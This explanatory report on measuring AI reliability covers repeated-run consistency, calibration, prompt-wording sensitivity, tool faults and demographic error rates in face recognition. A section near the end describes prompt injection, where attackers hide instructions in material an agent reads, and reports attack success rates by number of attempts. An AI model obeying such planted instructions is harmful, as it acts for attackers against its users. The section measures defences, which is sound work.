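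pass@k would have hidden nearly all of these differences. Kelly and colleagues also calculated family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. Twelve representative models all scored between 98.5% and 100% on it, while their family pass^4 scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the distance between the two figures was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points. A buyer with only the first figure would have seen hardly any difference between the best model and the worst.

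The errors of the best model, Astra, were concentrated in a small number of families. If each of its answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Someone who could describe in advance the families where Astra fails could give them to people to handle, like the company that sends its handwritten invoices to staff.

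The published breakdown partly provides such a description. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues report that letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on text and symbols. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions. A company that wants a model to process typed forms should therefore ask for the score on the 57 text-only families, because the overall score mostly reflects image reading, which the company doesn't need.

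Small differences between models on this exam may be due to chance. The four questions in a family are similar, so the evaluators calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of treating each question as independent evidence. With only 136 families, the margin of error on Astra's 92.4% could be as much as 4 or 5 percentage points either way. DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private, which makes it harder for suppliers to train on the answers but prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test.

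The exam's scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This strongly favors difficult questions. A question that each model gets wrong once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 2% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts, whereas one that each model gets wrong half the time would almost certainly produce an error. The seeds also had to make a failure look absurd, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value". A model that fails on 8% of these families may fail on a much smaller share of the simple questions people ask it.

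The selection could also affect the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that is difficult only for Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to be selected. This may have helped OpenAI's newer models, although the published results don't show by how much. However, the models on the panel were older than the ones at the top of the ranking, so a question that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong in May isn't necessarily hard for GPT-6.2 Astra.

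People make mistakes on these questions as well. At least three of four human raters correctly answered every seed in the final set, but Faisal reports that the raters' average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%, lower than that of the top five models. The exam therefore doesn't show that a person would get all 16 answers right where a model doesn't. A buyer who is replacing a manual process should measure how consistent its staff are before demanding perfect consistency from software.

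An assessor can use the same method with different questions. The hospital could draw 50 patient records at random, prepare three variations of each, and request a summary of every original and variation six times, for a total of 1,200 summaries. Because the hospital would not select records based on earlier failures, the results would estimate how the tool performs on the hospital's own work. That would still be too few summaries to confirm a failure limit of 1 in 1,000.

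### Consistency in 15 agents

Humanity's First Exam is restricted to single questions and answers, so that the results reflect the model and not the tools around it. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, which take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several stages. Every agent attempted every task five times.

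They measure how repeatable the results are with a score called outcome consistency. For each task t, they calculate the share of runs that succeeded, p̂ₜ, and then average over the T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The formula rescales the variance of the outcome and subtracts it from 1. A result that is either success or failure has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the two are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if every run ends the same way and close to 0 if success and failure are about equally likely. An early preprint of the paper stated this calculation incorrectly, so anyone reusing the formula should take it from the published version.

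| Successes in 5 runs | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row of the table matters to buyers because an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency. An agent that can do nothing would therefore have a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate repeatability from accuracy. It is useful for deciding whether failures can be identified beforehand, but pass^k is the right measure when the same request must succeed every time.

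Testing an agent with five runs also makes it look somewhat more consistent than it is. The random-failure invoice system has a long-run outcome consistency of 0.64. Its measured consistency would average 0.71 with five runs per invoice, because the system would happen to succeed all five times on more than half the invoices.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Many agents often failed to solve a task again after solving it once, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, and this variation matters to customers who pay by usage.

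Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more between runs. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

The researchers also rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models lost much more accuracy than others when the wording changed, and the latest models were generally only a little better. The same agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that an agent can recover from a broken tool but do worse when an instruction is reworded. They caution that the faults they tested cover only part of what an agent meets in real use.

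The clearest improvement was in calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. They sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks that succeeded:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

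Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 80% of them. On another 40 tasks, it reports 50% confidence and succeeds on 55%. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.92. Recent models did noticeably better on this measure than early ones, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to point out its own failures. If the random-failure system reported 90% confidence on every invoice, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a company decide which invoices to check. That requires what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, the chance that a successful task has a higher confidence score than a failed one. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. A company that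 plans to send only low-confidence cases to its staff should test discrimination on its own tasks, since good results on one kind of work did not carry over to another.

How far these findings apply to other agents is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each benchmark, and they say a different one could produce a different pattern. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24.

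Those errors matter to buyers because repeated runs can't reveal them. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly in all five runs is marked as failing all five, and its record looks like that of an agent that consistently can't do the task. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 verified tasks, accuracy and calibration were both much higher on the verified tasks. Calibration improved because the faulty keys had made correct and confident agents look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. An assessor who finds a task the system fails in every run should check the answer key before concluding that the system is at fault.

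### Whether greater capability would make these measures redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would succeed every time, so evaluators would only need to measure capability. This is partly right. If runs are independent, pass^k can't fall below accuracyᵏ, so a system that is 99.99% accurate must have a pass^8 of at least 99.92%. At that accuracy, a separate test of eight repeated runs would add very little.

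How much accuracy is enough depends on how often people use the system. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed (pass^8) is at least 99.2%, but the chance of a thousand successes in a row could be as low as 37%. A company that handles a thousand identical requests a week would need to know whether the system fails on certain tasks every time or on any task occasionally.

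Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be very reliable on the tasks it can handle. Their results support this for the models they tested. The smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones, and two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. But all of the agents still failed on some tasks, so the results don't rule out that the gap between accuracy and reliability will disappear as accuracy approaches 100%.

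Much of the disagreement depends on what "capability" means. If it means the hardest problem a model can solve, current evidence contradicts the objection. Kelly and colleagues note that models have contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow, and can still fail on tasks that people consider routine. If it means the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes correctly, the objection is true, but the assessor still needs results from a very large number of ordinary tasks like the buyer's own to know that the share is 99.99% and not 99%.

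An assessor can make a purchase without settling the argument. A supplier that believes its product no longer gives inconsistent results can run each of the buyer's tasks ten times and report the number of successes for each. If the supplier is right, nearly every task will have ten successes.

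## Changed wording, faulty tools and deliberate attack

Repeating one request shows how much a system varies when nothing else changes. In daily use, the request and its surroundings change too. One nurse asks for "a summary of this patient's record" and another types "summarize pt notes pls". The records system sometimes responds too slowly, and a scanned letter may contain text that somebody planted to mislead the tool. An assessor can treat all of these as one quantity, the lowest score over a stated set of conditions:

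worst-case score over S = minimum of score(c) over every condition c in the set S

Adding a condition to the set can reduce the lowest score but can't raise it. Suppose the hospital's tool gets 97% of summaries right with the supplier's recommended wording and 93% with the worst of ten wordings that staff use. If it gets 85% right when the records system returns incomplete data, the lowest score across the wordings and that fault is 85%. Against somebody trying to make it fail, it might get 40%. A supplier could truthfully call 93%, 85% or 40% the worst case, depending on which conditions the set includes.

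### Testing a set of rewordings

The evaluator first needs variants of each request. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule-based program, FormatSpread, that changes only the layout of a prompt (the text given to a model), such as its capital letters, its spacing and the punctuation between a label and its content. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses paraphrases of whole requests. GPT-4 wrote ten for each request, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand.

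The evaluator must then check that each variant still means the same thing, because a wrong answer to a garbled question is not a failure of the model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepted a change if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt kept everything needed to reach it. An AI grader checked 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 samples per combination. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the variant kept all the crucial information. That is enough to measure a loss of several percentage points, but not to test the hospital's limit of 1 failure in 1,000, since 2 faulty variants in 1,000 could cause more apparent failures than the tool itself.

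Finally, the evaluator runs every variant on every task and reports the average score, the lowest score and the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the highest score minus the lowest. If the scores for ten wordings range from 93% to 98%, the spread is five points.

### The lowest wording or each task's lowest result

Evaluators calculate "the lowest score" in two ways that can give very different results. In this invented test, a tool summarizes five records using three wordings of the instruction, and 1 marks a correct summary.

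| Record | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Record's lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The lowest score of any single wording is 60%, for wording C. The average of each record's own lowest result is only 20%, because different wordings fail on different records. With sᵢᵥ as the score of task i under wording v, and N tasks,

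(1/N) × Σᵢ minᵥ sᵢᵥ ≤ minᵥ (1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢᵥ

The left side can never be higher than the right. Each record's lowest result is at most its result with wording C, so the average of the lowest results is at most wording C's average. The two sides are equal only when one wording gives the lowest result, or ties for it, on every record.

The score for the worst single wording suits a product that inserts each request into a fixed template, because every task then uses the same wording. When users type their own requests, the average of each task's lowest result is more informative, because it gives the share of tasks that succeed with every listed wording. That average doesn't measure how often requests fail. A user who picked one of the three wordings at random would get a correct summary 73% of the time.

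Some of the drop to 20% may come from the system's inconsistency rather than from changes in wording. If all the variants were identical, the average of each task's lowest result would be pass^k, which falls as k rises whenever a system is inconsistent. An assessor can separate the two effects by running one typical wording as many times as there are variants. Suppose the hospital tries 12 wordings on 100 records, and the tool gets 84 right every time. If staff then repeat one wording 12 times and the tool gets 90 right every time, changes in wording account for about 6 of the 16 records that failed at least once in the first test.

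### Prompt-sensitivity experiments from 2023 to 2026

Sclar and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, varied by 76 points. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The layout could also change which model scored higher. When one LLaMA-2 model led another by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout about 14% of the time.

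Cao and colleagues tested models on 11 wordings of each request, the original and ten paraphrases, then averaged the lowest scores for each request. An AI judge estimated the chance that a model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's, so a score of 50% meant the two were equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average, but 9.4% when they took the lowest score for each request and 54.9% when they took the highest. Larger Llama models had higher average scores, but their scores were no steadier across wordings.

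The researchers could not find a way to identify the bad wordings in advance. Across the seven models they tested, hardly any wording was the worst for all of them. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat its own best and worst wordings for a request, it chose the better one 59% of the time, and the other models they asked did little better than chance. An assessor therefore has to run the variants instead of asking an expert or the model which ones look risky.

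*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid grading weakens much of the early evidence. Many evaluators graded answers by fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, and these rules can mark a correct answer wrong when a new template changes how the model expresses it. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates under rigid grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model graded the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues also graded mostly by probabilities, so their largest spreads may partly reflect the grading. Cao and colleagues avoided that problem by using an AI judge, although any inconsistency in the judge would also lower their minimum.

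Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than researchers had thought. Their results support this more strongly for each template's overall score than for individual questions. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template, even though the average score hardly moved. A buyer whose staff type their own requests would notice those changes.

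Later tests still found losses in stronger models. Romanou and colleagues applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
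| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos and similar slips lowered Opus 4.5's performance far more than fluent paraphrases did. A hospital should therefore build its variants from requests staff have typed, with the mistakes left in, because polished paraphrases would miss this larger drop. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make a question easier by standardizing its language.

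A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger earlier experiment, with 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing also changed the ranking. Combined changes can do more damage than any one alone. Some pairs of changes lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45% on a general-knowledge benchmark.

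More reasoning improved accuracy but made the models only slightly more robust. When Opus 4.5 worked through its answers step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 might lose less at a higher reasoning setting than the one in the table, and both companies have since released stronger models. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. The losses still fit what Rabanser and colleagues saw when they reworded tasks for agents.

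### Faulty tools and changed formats

Agents also depend on what their tools return. A tool may report an error, such as a timeout, or return data that looks normal but is incomplete or wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two by inserting one fault into tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The fault was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input field or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials.

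The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had inserted no fault, though some of those trials contained real errors from the test environment. A hospital's tool might similarly detect that the records system is down but accept an allergy list with one entry missing.

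Kraishan also measured how often an agent left its environment in the same state as it had in a run without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool clearly reduced the match rate, to 39.9%, but the effects of the other three faults were within the usual variation between runs. An evaluator who tested only with faults could have blamed them for differences that would have occurred anyway.

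In *OccuBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a worst-case figure directly. They gave agents 382 simulated professional tasks, such as emergency triage and customs processing, and measured the share completed under four conditions: no faults, error messages, silent faults, and a mixture of the two kinds of fault. Their robustness score is the lowest of the three completion rates with faults, divided by the rate without faults.

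| Model | Completed without faults | Lowest result with faults | Faults that gave the lowest result | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 67.0% | Mixture | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 63.1% | Silent faults | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 53.9% | Silent faults | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 46.9% | Mixture | 0.87 |

Across the nine models that Hu and colleagues tested with faults, error messages lowered the average completion rate from 67.5% to 62.6%, and silent faults lowered it to 53.4%. Gemini and Opus are less than a point apart without faults, but their lowest results differ by nine points. The robustness score ranks MiniMax M2.7 above GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 completes 67.0% of tasks at its lowest and MiniMax 46.9%. This can happen because the score is a ratio, so a weak system scores well if faults reduce its performance only a little. Since a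 requirement sets a level of performance, an assessor should compare it with the lowest completion rate and use the ratio only to see how much the faults reduced performance.

Scores also depend on the number of faults. Hu and colleagues normally inserted two per task, each affecting two tool calls in a row. As they increased the number from one to four, Opus 4.6's score fell from 71.5% to 60.2%. The results also depend on which language model simulates the tools. When GPT-5.2 replaced the usual simulator, the average completion rate of eight agents dropped from 67.9% to 29.3% even with no faults inserted, partly because GPT-5.2 invented facts and rules that were not in the task.

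Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, tested seven models on ten sets of tasks and found that faults lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. On one set of retail tasks, GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5% to 29.8% and MiniMax-M2.5 from 64.9% to 56.1%. The test was deliberately severe, with up to a 40% chance of a fault on each tool call, so a buyer should ask for results at a fault rate closer to the one in its own logs.

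They also distinguish between faults an agent can overcome by retrying, faults that require a different tool, and faults that make the task impossible. In the last case the agent should stop and pass the task to a person, but the benchmarks they used give no credit for doing so. An assessor who includes impossible tasks has to decide beforehand that a correct handover counts as a success.

The average can hide complete failures even when every model faces the same faults. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a simulated service that produced errors and duplicate entries. Over 50 runs each, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, on a scale where 1 means a complete and correct set of records. GPT-5's lowest score was 0 and Haiku's was 0.787, but GPT-5 reached 0.9 in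 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. A company that can detect and repeat a failed run might prefer GPT-5, but one that needs a usable result from every run would prefer Haiku.

The software around a model can remove these differences. On one of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues let that software handle the retries and duplicates, and seven models all submitted identical, correct data. When the models had to do this work themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. A buyer should run fault tests on the finished product, because the model's score alone could be much better or worse than the product's.

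### Why the figure falls as the search widens

A worst-case score depends partly on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for failures. Cao and colleagues calculated what Llama-2-70B-chat's score would have been if they had tested fewer wordings of each request.

| Wordings tried per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each request's lowest score | 29.2% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 9.4% |

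The model did not change. Its score fell because each additional wording could expose a weakness that the earlier ones had missed. If a task fails with 5% of reasonable wordings, ten wordings chosen at random will miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. The score falls more slowly as the easiest failures are found, but the eleventh wording still lowered it by half a point.

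A supplier that tries two wordings can honestly report a better worst case than a more careful competitor that tries eleven. Suppliers therefore have to report the number of wordings beside the worst-case figure. An assessor can compare two products only if both were tested on the same wordings, or at least on the same number from the same source.

How the evaluator chooses variants also matters. Given a fixed budget of test questions, FormatSpread spends half looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst, using the results so far to decide which layout to try next. A search guided by earlier results will usually find lower scores than the same number of random tries. Sclar and colleagues describe their spreads from ten random layouts as a lower bound on the true spread.

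### The worst case found and the worst case proved

A search for a system's worst-case performance may miss the conditions where the system does worst, so the lowest score it finds may be too high but not too low, apart from chance error in the scores. A mathematical proof can establish a minimum that the true worst-case performance can't fall below, though the true value may be higher. Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, have well-established measures of both kinds.

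Researchers who test classifiers often allow an attacker to change each color value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Even a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so nobody can test every combination. Robust accuracy, as evaluators usually measure it, is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a program has searched for a harmful change within the limit. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the label is correct and that no change within the limit can alter it. Therefore

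certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered images. An attack program finds changes that cause errors on 330 of those 940, leaving 610, and a proof shows that no allowed change can cause an error on 420 of the 610. The worst-case accuracy is then between 42% and 61%, so the classifier fails a requirement of 70% and meets one of 40%. If the requirement is 50%, the assessor can't tell whether the classifier meets it until a better attack or proof settles enough of the remaining 190 images. An attack can show that a system fails a requirement, but only a proof can show that it meets one under every condition the requirement covers.

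One way to obtain a proof is to replace each color value with the range of values it could take, then calculate the range of every later result in the classifier. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculated ranges tend to be too wide. For a number x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms as separate ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers of calculation, so the program may fail to certify a safe image, although they never cause it to certify an unsafe one.

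A guarantee covers only the conditions in its set, so a proof about small changes in color doesn't cover a rotated picture or a dirty lens. For language models, the set is hard to define, since no formula identifies every sentence with the same meaning. An assessor can still obtain guarantees for narrower questions. If a product offers users a menu of 12 fixed wordings and always gives the same output for the same input, testing all 12 gives the exact worst-case score for the tasks tested. Read-only access for the hospital's tool provides another such guarantee.

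### Attack success by number of attempts

The attack that developers most often measure against agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions. Evaluators report the attack success rate at k attempts, which is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. This is the same as pass@k, counting a successful attack as a pass. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the average of each scenario's lowest result, the same quantity that Cao and colleagues calculated for rewordings.

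Anthropic publishes such rates in system cards, the documents developers release with new models. The figures below, for several of its Claude Opus models, come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own tests.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
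|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
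| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

An assessor can't work out the success rates for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. The measured rate at 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

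Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in one product but failed in most scenarios in another, so a buyer needs the rate for the setting in which it will use the model. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because Gray Swan's test and the number of attempts were the same for both. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this external benchmark.

Other developers report less, or report it differently. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, while Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5% for a browser agent without safeguards. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 gives 3.7%, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's rate because OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, whereas Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model, across 129 browser environments. The attacker's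 skill and freedom to adapt are part of the set of conditions, as is the number of attempts. Google and Meta gave no figure in their model cards.

The unit of a success rate can mislead even when a report gives the number of attempts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but calculated the success rate as a share of all attacks. Anthropic's chart shows a rate for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The 1.4% is not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts gets through. If every environment received all 100 attempts, the share of environments with at least one success could be as low as 1.4%, if every attempt succeeded in those few, or as high as 100%, if each had one or two successes. A hospital that wants protection from an outsider with 100 attempts needs to know the share of environments breached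 within 100 attempts.

In Anthropic's later browser test, the attacker breached Opus 5 in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share that this attacker could breach might still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A more skilled attacker might breach more, and the test can't rule that out because its result comes from a search for successful attacks.

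## Groups, sites and conditions where the system does worst

A system can fail some people far more often than others even when no tool breaks and nobody attacks it. The figure for this is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group of cases the system handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g / cases in g)

Groups can be wards, clinics, languages, kinds of document or people of different ages. The worst group's score is calculated much like the lowest score over a set of wordings. But an evaluator can run the same record with every wording, while a patient is on only one ward, so each group's score comes from different cases, and sometimes from very few.

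### Steps to a worst-group figure

The groups, such as the hospital's wards, come from the requirement, and the evaluator should write them down before seeing any results. Someone who looks at the results first can search for a grouping that makes the tool seem to perform equally well for every group, or one that makes it look terrible. Burnell and colleagues also advise evaluators to name the important features in advance where they can.

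Next, the evaluator checks that each group has enough cases. For an accuracy near 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way with 50 cases, 5 points with 140 and 3 points with 385. Ten cases are nearly useless, since a tool that gets 80% of a ward's summaries right has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The hospital can test extra records from small wards, as long as it weights each ward by its real share of the work in the overall average.

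The evaluator reports the count and interval for every group and names the group with the lowest result. In this invented test, the wards supplied records in proportion to their workloads.

| Ward | Summaries | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult medical | 600 | 570 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Surgical | 250 | 235 | 94% | 90–96% |
| Maternity | 50 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Children's | 100 | 88 | 88% | 80–93% |
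| All | 1,000 | 938 | 93.8% | 92–95% |

The worst-group accuracy is 88%, on the children's ward, although the true accuracy on the maternity ward could be lower because its interval extends slightly lower. If the hospital requires 85% on every ward, the test supports a pass only for the medical and surgical wards, and the other two need more cases. Checking a limit as strict as 1 failure in 1,000 would require thousands of cases from each ward.

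### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known worst-group result came from outside researchers. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. One of the classifiers was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

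Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the portraits by sex and skin type and reported the four combinations separately. A breakdown by sex alone would have shown a smaller gap, because the lower error rate for lighter-skinned women would have brought down the average for all women. About 270 portraits showed darker-skinned women, so the 34.5% error rate for that group has a margin of error of only about 6 points either way.

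In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that being named publicly pushed the three companies to improve, though the five companies may have differed in other ways. The audit also reused the original portraits, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new faces.

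### How NIST reports face recognition errors by group

Face recognition makes different errors from gender classification because it decides whether two photographs show the same person, rather than assigning a face to a category. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a miss fails to link two photographs of the same person. The software calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, and at that threshold some groups have much higher error rates than others.

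According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to begin reporting these differences in 2019. In its first report, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often varied by a factor of less than 3, so an assessor who looked only at miss rates would have missed the larger differences.

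For one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveler against a passport, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares people only with others in the same group, and it sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. The results table gives the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them, so a buyer can see the figure for the worst group.

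The overall error rate can be a poor guide to the rate for the worst-performing group. In the slide deck *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) shows one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. At a threshold meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons, the false match rate was 1 in 24,000 for men from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 for men from West Africa.

Algorithms with similar average accuracy can also differ in their error rates for the group they handle worst. Paravision, a face recognition company, compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest overall miss rates in June 2024. Biometric Update reported that the next best vendor's highest false match rate for any group was more than five times Paravision's. Paravision chose a comparison in which it comes out best, but the figures come from NIST's tests.

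A newer version of a system may make fewer errors on the worst-performing group, but only customers who update benefit. The vendor Cognitec reduced its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one submitted in 2024. UK police were still using a 2020 version when Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software in the Police National Database. The laboratory's results, published in December 2025, showed higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin.

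NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports miss rates and false alarm rates in searches of a whole database for eight groups, defined by two sexes and four regions of birth. NIST searched for 654,431 people in a database of about 350,000. A false alarm occurs when the software matches someone who isn't in the database to someone who is. In NIST's examples, one algorithm's false alarm rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, while another's is at most 3 times as high for any group.

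NIST also summarizes the spread by dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n rates) of all the groups' rates. If four groups have false alarm rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1.7 in 10,000 and the summary figure is 4.8. A value of 1 means all groups have the same rate.

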